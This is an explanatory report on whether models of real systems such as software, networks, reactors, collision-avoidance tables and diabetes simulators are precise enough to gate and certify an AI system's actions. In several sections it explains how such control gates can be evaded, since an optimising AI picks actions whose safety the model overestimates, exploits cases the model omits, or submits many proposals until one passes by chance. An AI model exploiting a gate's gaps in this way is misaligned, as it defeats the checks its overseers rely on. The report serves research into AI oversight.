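# Which real-world systems can be modelled precisely enough to certify AI actions

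## How a model can approve or refuse an AI system's actions

Approval by model is a proposed method for controlling AI systems that act on the world. An AI system proposes an action, such as opening a valve in a chemical plant or changing the power settings of a mobile-phone mast. A separate program then uses a mathematical model of the plant or network to check whether the action could push anything past limits that people have agreed in advance. If the program finds that the result would stay within the limits, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a simpler and better understood action replaces it.

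Part of the appeal is that nobody has to understand the AI system. A power company could in principle take instructions from a machine whose reasoning no engineer can follow, provided that a trustworthy gate checks them before they reach the switchgear. Whether the gate can be trusted depends on its model. People use models of telecommunications networks, electricity grids, chemical plants, road traffic, epidemics and national economies every day, with very unequal success, and a gate built on a poor model will certify dangerous actions.

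*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the proposal in general form. Its seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper starts from the objection that tests can find examples of bad behaviour but cannot show that none remains. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for several months, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Test results also hold only for conditions like those of the test, and a capable AI system tends to change the conditions it works in.

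### World model, specification and verifier

A method for certifying an AI system's actions has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how a real-world system responds to actions and outside events. A safety specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier is a procedure that uses the world model to check whether an action, or a whole policy for choosing actions, meets the specification. The verifier produces a certificate, which is evidence that others can check, but the certificate holds only relative to the world model.

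In the formal version, the world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Returning a set allows for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. An engineer may know that a pump fails between one and three times in every thousand starts, but not the exact rate. The model can include the whole range, and the verifier must then account for all of it. The specification gives each pairing of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The guarantee can therefore be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than an absolute assurance. However, Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, erring on the side of caution where it can. Few models in practical use meet that requirement.

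They rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked:

- Level 0: there is no world model. Assumptions about the world lie unstated in the AI system's training data.
- Level 1: a trained simulator that nobody can see inside.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have already proposed.
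- Level 3: causal models with probabilities attached, perhaps written with the help of machine learning, which human experts have audited in full.
- Level 4: models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the basic laws of physics.
- Level 5: again no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

The phrase "if it worked" matters here, because a level-4 model of a city's traffic would be very useful but nobody has one. The models that power engineers and epidemiologists use are nearest to level 3, since experts wrote them and can read them, though many of their parameters are fitted to past data. One gate can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people can hand-write accurate enough models of systems as complex as human users, the world economy or a sensitive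 ecosystem. They look to AI to write or learn these models, and name predictive accuracy as a main challenge for the ones AI writes.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose the specification sets a limit L on some quantity, say the pressure in a vessel. The AI system proposes an action a. The gate first estimates the present state, and because sensors are imperfect it keeps every state s that the readings allow. It then predicts the pressure for each of those states, for each disturbance w that the system has to withstand, and for each model m that the evidence has not ruled out. It keeps the worst result. From the room left between that result and the limit it subtracts a margin, a distance held back to absorb whatever error the sets of states, disturbances and models have missed. The action passes if any room remains:

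max y(s, a, w, m) + margin ≤ L

Here y is the predicted pressure, and the maximum runs over every s, w and m in the allowed sets.

In *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), Barak Or, who heads a company in the field, works through a small case of this kind, a warehouse robot in an aisle. The robot moves at 1.2 metres per second, takes a quarter of a second to react and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared. It travels 0.30 metres before the brakes act and another 0.45 metres while braking, so with a margin of 0.20 metres it needs 0.95 metres of clear floor. When something blocks part of the view and the distance the robot can rely on shrinks to 0.80 metres, the gate refuses the action.

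The physics alone required only 0.75 metres, so the action would have passed without the margin. A slower version would pass even with the margin, because the same formula gives 0.76 metres at 1.0 metre per second. For this reason, Or also allows the gate to modify an action, hand control to a fallback or refer the decision to a person, rather than only approve or refuse.

A fallback is a simple, trusted action or controller that takes over when the gate refuses an action or the model's accuracy is in doubt. The robot can just stop, but a car in moving traffic can't just switch off its controller, and many industrial processes are also hard to halt. Before the gate approves an action, it should therefore check that a working fallback will still exist afterwards, a condition the inequality above leaves out. Otherwise, it may approve an action that breaks no limit immediately but leaves no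 safe action to take next.

### Three ways to be wrong

The robot's gate can fail because of three kinds of error. Structural error means the model leaves out a mechanism. For example, the stopping formula assumes steady braking, so it doesn't account for wheels sliding on a wet floor. Input error means the formula is right but the model is wrong about outside conditions, as when a worker walks into the aisle at a moment when the model assumed nobody would. State error means the starting point is wrong, even if the laws and outside conditions are right, as when the robot works from an old map that still shows the aisle as empty.

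State, input and structural errors look alike to an operator at first, because each makes the measurement disagree with the prediction, but they need different remedies. More sensors reduce state error, or the gate can allow for it by considering more possible states. Better forecasts reduce input error, or the gate can allow for larger disturbances. Structural error is harder to handle because the gate checks only the models on its list, which cannot include a mechanism nobody has thought of. Only the margin protects against such a mechanism, and its size is partly a guess.

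State error can undermine more than one check at once. In Or's example, a stale map of the aisle can cause errors in both the planner that proposes the shortcut and the low-level controller that accepts the speed command. Because both rely on the same wrong map, the two checks provide roughly as much protection as one.

To approve or refuse an action, a model must predict what the action will change. A good record of forecasting what will happen does not qualify it to do this. For example, if operators start the reserve generators whenever a shortage threatens, a model fitted to the control room's records will correctly find that shortages tend to accompany reserve starts. That pattern is useful for forecasting shortages, but using it to choose actions would wrongly suggest that leaving the reserves off prevents them.

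Conversely, a model may forecast a quantity poorly but still predict well how an action will change it. An engineer who cannot forecast tomorrow's electricity demand may know quite precisely how closing one switch will change the flow on one line. Some safety specifications make use of this by limiting the harm an action adds compared with doing nothing. These specifications help only if doing nothing is tolerable.

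### How confidence decays with time

Dalrymple and colleagues give a lower bound on the probability that a certified policy is safe in reality. If the specification covers n steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that the verifier has proved safe relative to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1−ε)^n. This is because the policy is safe if the model is right at every step. The model is right at each step with probability at least 1−ε, and these probabilities multiply over the n steps.

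Over 1,000 steps, the bound depends heavily on ε. If ε is 0.001, meaning the model is right 99.9% of the time, the bound is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If ε is 0.000001, it is about 99.9%. A thousand steps last under seventeen minutes at one decision a second and nearly three years at one a day.

The bound multiplies the chances of success at each step, which is valid only if ε limits the probability of error at each step given that every earlier step went well. If ε is only the error rate of each step taken by itself, the errors might all fall on different runs, and the lower bound drops to 1−nε, which is zero for 1,000 steps at ε = 0.001. The bound also counts every model error as a breach of safety, but most errors in practice do no harm, so the true probability of safety may be far higher.

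Someone then has to determine ε. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below one in a million takes about three million independent trials without an error. A network controller that acts every second could complete those trials in five weeks, but a policy that changes once a day would need more than 8,000 years. A record of past actions can therefore establish a small ε for fast, repetitive systems, while for slow ones it has to come from theory, if it can be established at all. Neither method is much use if the AI system's actions differ from those in the record.

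### Why a strong optimiser is harder on a model

A capable AI system will choose different actions from people who use the model in the ordinary way. People choose actions for reasons that have little to do with the model's mistakes. An AI system that searches for the action with the best predicted result tends to pick actions whose results the model overestimates, because in the model's predictions they look the same as good actions.

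The size of the effect can be calculated for a simple case in which 1,000 candidate actions are equally safe and the model misjudges each one by an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero. The expected error for a randomly chosen action is zero, but the action that looks safest is the one with the largest error in its favour, so the model overestimates its safety by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. The average is 1.5 standard deviations with ten candidates, 2.5 with a hundred and 4.9 with a million.

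A margin of two standard deviations would cover about 98% of actions chosen without regard to the model's errors. But about 23 of the 1,000 candidates have favourable errors larger than that, and the search will almost always select one of them, even if the AI system has no bad intent. To give the action the search selects the same 98% protection, the margin has to grow to about 4.1 standard deviations.

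In real cases, the winner's error can be smaller or larger than this calculation gives. Candidate actions differ in quality, and if their true differences are as large as the model's errors, the winner's average error falls to about 2.3 standard deviations. Similar actions also share errors, so 1,000 candidates may be equivalent to far fewer independent draws. But many real errors have fatter tails than the normal distribution, which makes the largest errors larger.

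Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the same danger for safety specifications, under the name of Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks harm well in normal use may stop tracking it once a system optimises against the measure. World models are just as vulnerable to this. A worst-case check offers some protection. If the real system lies inside the set of states, disturbances and models that the gate considers, every approved action is safe, however the AI system found it. The AI system can exploit only what the set leaves out, so designers should err towards a larger set, limit how many proposals the AI system may submit to the gate, and measure the model's errors on actions that the AI system has chosen.

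### Objections and replies

Sceptics mostly accept the logic of such proofs but doubt the premises. A proof can establish that a controller keeps within limits in a model, but not that the real steel, traffic or crowd will behave as the model does. Physics, chemistry and biology do not supply complete, usable rules for systems of practical size. Even if they did, someone would have to measure the starting condition in enough detail to apply them. Most of the dangers people fear from advanced AI act through human bodies and minds, for which both the rules and the measurements are missing. On this view, a gate can at best offer a guarantee about a rough approximation of the system, over a short time.

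Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing programs, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that supplying a world model, a specification and a verifier only moves the safety problem, because the developer still has to convince everyone else that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather see the effort go directly into asking what could go wrong and why. The talk's example is a proposal to make DNA synthesis machines prove that each sequence is safe for humans, which Hatfield-Dodds estimates would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds still wants formal verification among the safety methods used.

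The DNA case shows that what must be modelled depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues list synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier early targets. Checking a sequence against a list of known pathogens needs no model of the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more ambitious system, which would verify that a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. That system needs a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, so the objection applies directly to it but not to the first target.

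One reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model is that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens as the model becomes less reliable. This works for uncertainty the modeller knows about, but less well when the model is missing a mechanism.

One proposal is to model human behaviour as a set of possible actions. The model lists everything a driver might do, from no braking to full braking, rather than predicting what a given driver will do. The verifier then has to show that the AI system's action is safe in every case. This avoids pretending that people are predictable, but it is hard to decide what the set should include. If it includes everything a person could conceivably do, almost no action will pass. If it includes only reasonable behaviour, somebody will eventually do something the proof did not cover. How well a compromise works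 has to be determined separately for each system.

The third reply is to monitor at run time and have a backup controller take over if observations stop matching the model. Designers can also issue certificates for a limited period and renew them. Shorter periods alone do not raise the overall floor. At ε = 0.001, each block of 100 steps has a floor of about 90%, but ten such blocks in a row have a floor of 37%. Shorter periods help only if the check between blocks catches a failing model before the harm is done.

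The paper also argues that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous would itself show that accurate world models are possible. This seems weak, because a dangerous plan has to work only once, along one path, while a gate has to be right about every action it passes. A trained network's knowledge of the world is also not a model that anyone can audit. The paper's other argument is that every safety method rests on beliefs about the world, and in a world model those beliefs are at least written down where others can dispute them. This is hard to answer, but even on this argument the beliefs may be false, and it doesn't establish which systems have models good enough to rely on.

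### How a funded programme has sorted the domains

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has been trying to turn the proposal into working tools since 2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, initially directed it. The original aim was to show AI working in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind "gatekeepers", which this report calls gates.

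The plan has changed twice. The programme dropped a phase of machine-learning research just before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the needed skills. The programme moved the £18 million for that work to its software tools. In May 2026 Nora Ammann, by then the director, reported in *Safeguarded AI*, a new statement of the programme's thesis, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She turned the programme towards making society more resilient.

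The new thesis puts cybersecurity first. As the tools mature, the programme hopes to move on to systems in which software interacts with physical or operational processes. Ammann's examples include energy, transport, telecommunications and industrial processes. Some of these systems would be controlled automatically, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup certified together, while others would get only certified advice. An appendix lists industrial process control in the first group, under control systems, and grid dispatch, traffic signalling and telecommunications networks in the second, under decision support.

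In epidemiology, macroeconomics, climate and ecology, the goal is models that people can audit, combine and use in important decisions, "not certified autonomy". The reasons given are mixed evidence and uncertain causes. Ammann suggests that verification in these fields may have to aim for consistency, rather than correctness as it does elsewhere. A consistent model can still be wrong, so certifying its consistency does not justify letting an AI system act on it. This ordering of fields is a funder's judgement about where effort will be worthwhile, and it includes no comparison of how often the models in each field have failed.

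### Why software comes first

The case for starting with software is partly practical. Dalrymple told ARIA that results come faster in information technology, and that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the open internet for data that once went over dedicated wires. The leading candidate for a first demonstration was a firewall with a proof of correctness.

A program comes closer than any other system to having a complete world model. It runs on a machine that people designed to obey written rules, and its state consists of bits that anyone with access can read exactly. Its possible inputs, up to a given size, are finite, and a proof can cover them all at once.

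Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI developer worked with the company Theorem to have its model Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks. The proofs ran to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*. The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which looks for crashes by running programs on large numbers of generated inputs. The proofs establish these properties for every possible input, not just the sample that such testing covers.

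EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the conditions under which the proofs hold. They cover 239 entry points into the libraries and inputs under 64 megabytes. They assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Within those limits, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, though the libraries may still contain other bugs. These conditions define the domain of validity, the range in which the model has been shown to match the real system, more precisely than is possible for any traffic or economic model.

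As proofs become easier to produce, assurance depends more on what remains unproved. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. Nobody needs to read the roughly 6.5 million lines of proof, because a machine checks them. But the proof rests on about 26,000 lines of specification and processor model that people have to take on trust, and an error in those lines can make the proof irrelevant.

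Such errors are also common when AI writes the model. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a verification firm, reports a benchmark in which leading AI models wrote formal descriptions of real software. The descriptions scored near 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the actual code. When asked to describe one particular program, Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with the program. That description could at least be compared with the program's code, whereas an epidemic has no code to compare a model against.

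Structural error occurs even in formally verified software systems, which are the best-modelled systems people have. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into such systems through physical properties of the hardware that the proofs had left out.

### Five questions for any system

The less a system resembles software, the more of these advantages it loses, though not necessarily all at once. Five questions help identify which ones remain.

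1. Can its state be measured? The readings have to arrive before they go stale, and they have to include settings and faults as well as the obvious quantities. Where they do not, the gate must allow for many possible states, and it will refuse actions that were in fact safe.
2. Are its laws known? They need to hold in the conditions to which an optimising AI system might push it, which may lie outside anything in the operating record.
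3. Are the disturbances bounded? A worst-case check needs a worst case. If demand, weather or equipment failure can exceed any figure that the designers would be willing to plan for, the certificate covers only the milder events.
4. Do people change their behaviour in response? If they react to the action, or to news of the rule behind it, the act of control can alter the very laws that the model took from past data.
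5. Is there a fallback that works in time? It has to bring the system to a tolerable condition before the harm becomes irreversible, starting from the moment when somebody could realistically notice that the model was wrong.

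## How regulators decide that a model may support a safety decision

Regulators had to answer versions of these five questions long before anyone proposed gates for AI, because some safety claims are too dangerous to test directly. Engineers can't safely drain the coolant from a working nuclear power station to check whether its emergency pumps would save the core, or fly airliners at each other to test a collision alarm. Nuclear, aviation and medical regulators have each accepted a model as evidence instead, and their decisions show how much precision they have required in practice for different purposes.

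### Reactor cooling and the 59 runs

A loss-of-coolant accident begins when a pipe breaks and the water that cools a reactor's core escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. Emergency pumps have to get water back into the core before heat destroys the cladding, the metal tubing around the fuel. In the United States, the plant's operator has to calculate how well this emergency cooling would work. Among other limits, the calculated cladding temperature must not exceed 2,200°F (about 1,204°C).

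For years the calculation had to follow a prescribed method with pessimistic assumptions in individual steps. Operators had to assume, for example, 20% more decay heat than the standard figures of 1971. Such a method is easy to check, but combining many pessimistic assumptions hides how close the plant would really come to the limit. In 1983, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided to let operators use statistical analysis to relax the assumptions that the rule did not strictly require. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins*, by Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, explains that since a 1988 revision of the rule, operators may instead submit a best-estimate calculation, meaning a simulation that aims to be realistic, provided they quantify its uncertainty. NRC rules still allow the old method.

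The operator must show a "high probability" that the core stays within the limits. The NRC's guide to doing so, *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), proposes 95% as high enough, according to the paper *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*. Since engineers can't simulate every possible accident, they must also state how confident they are that the 95% has been reached. The usual standard, called the 95/95 criterion, requires at least 95% confidence that at least 95% of cases stay within the limit.

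In the simplest case, meeting it takes 59 runs of the simulation. Engineers don't know the exact power of the core when the pipe breaks, or how quickly heat will pass from the fuel to the steam. They give each uncertain input a probability distribution, draw one value of each at random and run the simulation, which produces a peak cladding temperature. Let T be the temperature that 95% of all such runs would stay below. Nobody knows T, but each run has a 95% chance of falling below it, so n independent runs all fall below it with probability 0.95^n. In every other case the hottest run is at or above T, and engineers can safely use it as an upper estimate. For 95% confidence they need

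0.95^n ≤ 0.05

With 58 runs the left side is 0.0510, and with 59 it is 0.0485. If the hottest of 59 runs stays within the limit, the criterion is met.

The required number of runs is the same for five uncertain inputs or fifty, and for any shape of distribution. This helps when each run takes a lot of computing time, but the estimate is crude. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tried the method on a normal distribution, where the true 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The 59-run estimate was 2.31 standard deviations above the mean, about 41% too far. The error is on the safe side, and more runs reduce it. With 93 runs, engineers can use the second-hottest result and still meet the criterion, and that result averages about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean.

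Random sampling deals with uncertain inputs, but it can't reveal structural error, because all 59 runs use the same equations. Experiments have exposed such errors. In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small mock-up with an electrically heated core. The designers had not expected what happened: steam pressure kept most of the emergency water away from the core, and the water ran out through the break. A simulation that left out this effect would not have revealed it, however many times it was run.

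Experiments are also limited by their size. Between 1978 and 1985, engineers deliberately caused a series of coolant accidents in the Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor, also in Idaho. It produced 50 megawatts of heat, compared with about 3,000 in a commercial plant. A code that matches the small reactor may still be wrong about the large one, so the method that Boyack and colleagues describe treats scaling and applicability as separate questions from uncertainty. The 95/95 figure is meaningful only if engineers have good answers about scaling and applicability.

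The criterion would be far too weak if applied unchanged to an AI system's everyday actions. A 5% chance of breaking the limit during an accident is tolerable because the accident itself is so unlikely. A controller that acted once a minute with the same 5% chance each time would break its limit 72 times a day on average.

The confidence figure also assumes that the operator submits only one design. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 designs, each of which breaks the limit in slightly more than 5% of cases, so none should pass. About 48 of them will pass a 59-run test by luck. To keep the chance of any false pass below 5%, engineers would need to run each design 194 times. This is feasible, but somebody has to count the designs tried, because the number of runs needed depends on that count.

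### A collision alarm computed from a model

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system as a last defence, independent of air traffic control. It tracks nearby aircraft by radio and first issues a traffic advisory, which warns the pilots to watch for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend" that pilots must normally follow at once, even against a controller's orders. The system now in service, TCAS II, uses fixed rules and has substantially reduced the risk of collision, but its logic is difficult to modify, as Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) explain in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has therefore developed a successor, ACAS X, which selects its advisories from a table computed in advance from a model.

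The model has to be probabilistic because sensors are noisy and pilots' behaviour varies, as Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) point out in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. Earlier versions of the method assumed that pilots respond to every alert in the same predictable way. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that safety can suffer when real pilots respond differently, and they assign probabilities to the responses instead.

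To build the table, engineers divide an encounter into a grid of states, each combining such things as the height difference between the aircraft, their vertical speeds and the advisory already in force. The model gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state in the next time step, for every advisory the system could issue. A near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a very large cost. An alert carries a small one, because pilots stop trusting an alarm that sounds too often. The score of advisory a in state s is then

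Q(s, a) = −cost(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the advisories a′ available there. Dynamic programming first scores the final moments of an encounter, when the outcome is known, and then works backwards, calculating the scores at each time step from those at the step after it. In flight, the system estimates the current state, interpolates between the scores at the nearest grid points and issues the advisory with the highest score.

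Engineers then test the table in simulated encounters, over billions of virtual flight hours according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *ACAS X*. In FAA studies based on real encounters, ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improved safety by 20% over TCAS II and cut alerts by 65%, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). However, simulations can only sample the possible encounters. Dynamic programming, like any strong optimiser, also tends to pick advisories whose safety its model overestimates.

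Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, checked the table against a second model that was not used to compute it. This is close to what a gate does. Their model describes the motion of the two aircraft by differential equations. It assumes that the other aircraft, the intruder, flies straight at a constant vertical speed, and that the pilot starts to obey an advisory within a set delay and with at least a set acceleration. For each advisory, they worked out a region of positions and speeds and proved that, from anywhere in it, the advisory avoids a near collision however the pilot carries it out within those limits. A computer checked the proof. They then compared these regions with the table's advice at all 648 billion state combinations for which it holds scores. The comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

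In about 15 billion states, the table's advisory failed the test although another advisory would have passed. In one example, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 4,000 feet ahead, 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. They are closing at 200 feet per second, so they will pass each other in 20 seconds. If both keep their vertical speeds, the climbing aircraft passes about 560 feet above the intruder. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who levels off at once and receives no further instruction passes within about 30 feet of the intruder.

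Most of the 15 billion are much less alarming than this. ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later, to avoid disturbing pilots who turn out to be in no danger. When Jeannin and colleagues allowed for a second advisory, the number of failures fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the pilot's assumed delay and acceleration. Some of those may also be harmless, since the proved conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary. The designers had already found the "do not climb" fault through simulation and were correcting it. The formal check therefore gave them a long list of specific cases to test, but it did not uncover a disaster that testing had missed.

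Its guarantees also have gaps. Jeannin and colleagues assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions, and they checked the grid points but not the interpolated advice between them, so they call the comparison a thorough test rather than a verification. The proof does not cover an intruder that turns or changes its rate of climb. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer later relaxed that restriction in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2022) by treating the encounter as a game in which the two aircraft make independent decisions.

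### What happens below 900 feet

On 29 January 2025, an airliner on final approach to Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The airliner's collision avoidance system, TCAS II, issued a traffic advisory about 19 seconds before the collision. It did not instruct the pilots to climb because TCAS II blocks all resolution advisories when an aircraft descends below 900 feet, and the airliner was at about 450 feet. The NTSB concluded that the system had worked as designed but was ineffective.

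The cutoff marks the edge of the domain in which the designers let the system give orders. They set it because, at the time, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off could trigger resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes these false alarms easier to avoid, but nobody adjusted the cutoff. A domain of validity can therefore go out of date even if the system stays the same. In this case it had become too narrow and excluded some of the busiest and most dangerous airspace in the country.

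Investigators asked five of the airline's pilots about the altitudes at which the system stops giving certain alerts, and only one correctly gave the cutoff for resolution advisories. The airline also trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. A pilot who doesn't know about the cutoff could take the absence of an instruction to mean that none is needed. A gate for AI actions needs to avoid this ambiguity by giving clearly different signals for "safe according to the model" and "the model does not apply here". It also needs a fallback for the second case, which over the Potomac was the pilots' eyesight, at night and against city lights.

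ACAS Xa would not have issued an instruction either, since it has the same cutoffs. In simulations for the NTSB, lowering the cutoff to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision in this encounter by more than 90% with ACAS Xa and by more than 65% with TCAS II. The simulations assumed that pilots obey every instruction within seconds. They also replayed only one encounter, so they can't show how many unnecessary alerts a lower cutoff would cause at other airports. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study whether it could safely lower the cutoffs.

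A display using ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast, would also have helped by giving the airliner's crew a first alert 59 seconds before the collision. In November 2026, House and Senate lawmakers agreed on requirements for this equipment (Walsh 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). ADS-B In reduces state error, but installing it does not alone change the cutoff.

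### Virtual patients in place of animals

An artificial pancreas for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin, connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through an algorithm that decides the dose. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to seizures, coma and death. Developers used to test their algorithms on animals before human trials. In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a computer simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova in place of animal tests. Clinical trials in people were still required, as Cobelli (2022) explains in *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*.

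*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, 2009) describes the simulator's three parts. The first is 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children, whose metabolisms vary about as much as those of real patients. The second simulates the errors of particular glucose sensors, and the third simulates how particular pumps deliver insulin. Including the hardware matters because an algorithm that works with perfect readings may overdose a patient whose sensor reads too high. Developers had shown that the simulator reproduced how patients' glucose rose and fell after meals. The University of Virginia reported that the FDA's decision cut development from several years to six months.

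The simulator only had to be at least as useful as the animal evidence it replaced, and animals are also imperfect models of people with diabetes. This is a lower standard than an AI gate would usually have to meet, because a gate replaces human judgement or a trusted controller that may already work well.

The simulator's later record justified keeping the human trials. Its model of glucose came from measurements on 204 healthy people, according to a doctoral thesis by Visentin. *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014) reports that when developers began to test artificial pancreases on patients, hypoglycaemia was much more frequent than in the virtual population. This structural error was dangerous because it made overdoses look rarer than they were. In 2013 the simulator's developers revised the model, partly by making insulin act more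 strongly once glucose falls below a threshold.

Because the FDA had let the simulator replace only animal testing, the error surfaced in trials monitored by medical staff rather than among patients using the devices at home. The agency later approved an artificial pancreas based on the Virginia research, but only after a large clinical trial, MLO reported in *FDA approves UVA-developed artificial pancreas*.

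### Matching the evidence to the risk

The FDA has since turned this kind of reasoning into a general method. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) asks developers to first state the question they want to answer and exactly how the model will help answer it, which the agency calls the context of use. They then rate the model's influence, meaning how much the decision rests on the model compared with other evidence, and the consequence of a wrong decision, such as harm to a patient. The higher these ratings, the more evidence developers need that the code is correct, that its results match experiments and that those experiments resemble the intended use.

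Under this scheme, a model's credibility is judged separately for each use. The diabetes simulator has great influence when it replaces animal trials, but an error would have limited consequences because the next step is a supervised trial. If it replaced human trials, it would need far stronger evidence, even with the same accuracy, because the next step would be general use.

An AI gate scores near the maximum on influence, because little other evidence supports an action whose reasoning nobody can follow. Designers can reduce the influence by adding an independent check, as Jeannin and colleagues did for ACAS X. They can also reduce the consequence by restricting the AI system to actions that operators can reverse or by keeping a fallback ready. Either change may be easier than making the model more accurate.

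Guidance written for AI does not yet settle how to approve an AI controller. The FDA's 2023 guidance covers models built on physics or physiology and excludes stand-alone machine learning. Its January 2025 draft applies the same ratings of influence and consequence to AI models, but only to those that produce evidence for decisions about drugs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's first proposed rules on AI, from November 2025, focus on systems that assist people or work in a team with them.

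### How far the precedents reach

These regulators asked whether cladding stays below a certain temperature, whether two aircraft keep a certain distance apart, or whether an algorithm is fit to try on volunteers. None of them had to decide whether a model was accurate in general. When the question is this narrow, modellers can tell which errors matter. The reactor code can be wrong about many details of the steam as long as it doesn't underestimate the temperature of the cladding.

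The limits also leave room for error. MIT Lincoln Laboratory estimates that about one in ten near mid-air collisions would be an actual collision. Doctors set the threshold for low blood glucose at 70 milligrams per decilitre, although serious impairment usually begins at lower levels. These margins absorb only small mistakes. They did not help with the emergency water that never reached the core, so regulators also want models tested against experiments.

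The precedents give the least guidance on new actions. Engineers can examine a reactor design, an advisory table or a dosing algorithm for years before anyone relies on it, and it stays the same until they submit a new version. A gate has to check actions that did not exist when engineers validated its model, so they have to validate the model across a range of possible actions and then keep the AI system within that range.

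## Telecommunications networks

Data networks are much like software. Routers, which pass data from one link to the next, follow instructions that engineers have written, and operators can read both the instructions and most of the network's current state. A verifier can therefore work out almost exactly where a network will send a given piece of data. Predicting whether the data will arrive in time is much harder, because that depends on how much traffic other users send.

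### Computing every packet's path

Data travels in packets, each with a header that holds the sender's and receiver's addresses. A router compares the header with its forwarding table and sends the packet out on the matching link. Firewalls drop packets with forbidden headers, and some devices rewrite headers. One widely used verifier represents a standard internet header with 261 yes-or-no variables, which allow about 4 × 10^78 combinations, so engineers can't test every header one by one.

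*Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, 2012) handles many headers at once by treating each as a string of bits and writing a set of them as a pattern in which x stands for either value. If headers had eight bits, 110xxxxx would cover 32 of them. Suppose a router sends exactly those 32 to a firewall that drops 1101xxxx. Subtracting the second pattern from the first leaves 1100xxxx, so 16 headers get through.

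The verifier models each device as a function that turns a set of incoming headers into a set of outgoing ones. To find out whether one machine can reach another, it starts with every possible header at the first machine and applies the functions along each path. If no headers are left at the second machine, no packet can reach it from the first. Otherwise, the verifier works backwards to find which headers the sender would have to use. On Stanford University's backbone network, this method took less than ten minutes to find every forwarding loop, a fault that sends packets round in circles.

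*Real Time Network Policy Checking using Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Chang and colleagues, 2013) describes a version of header space analysis fast enough to check network changes as they happen. On networks including Google's, checking a typical rule change against one policy took 50 to 500 microseconds on average.

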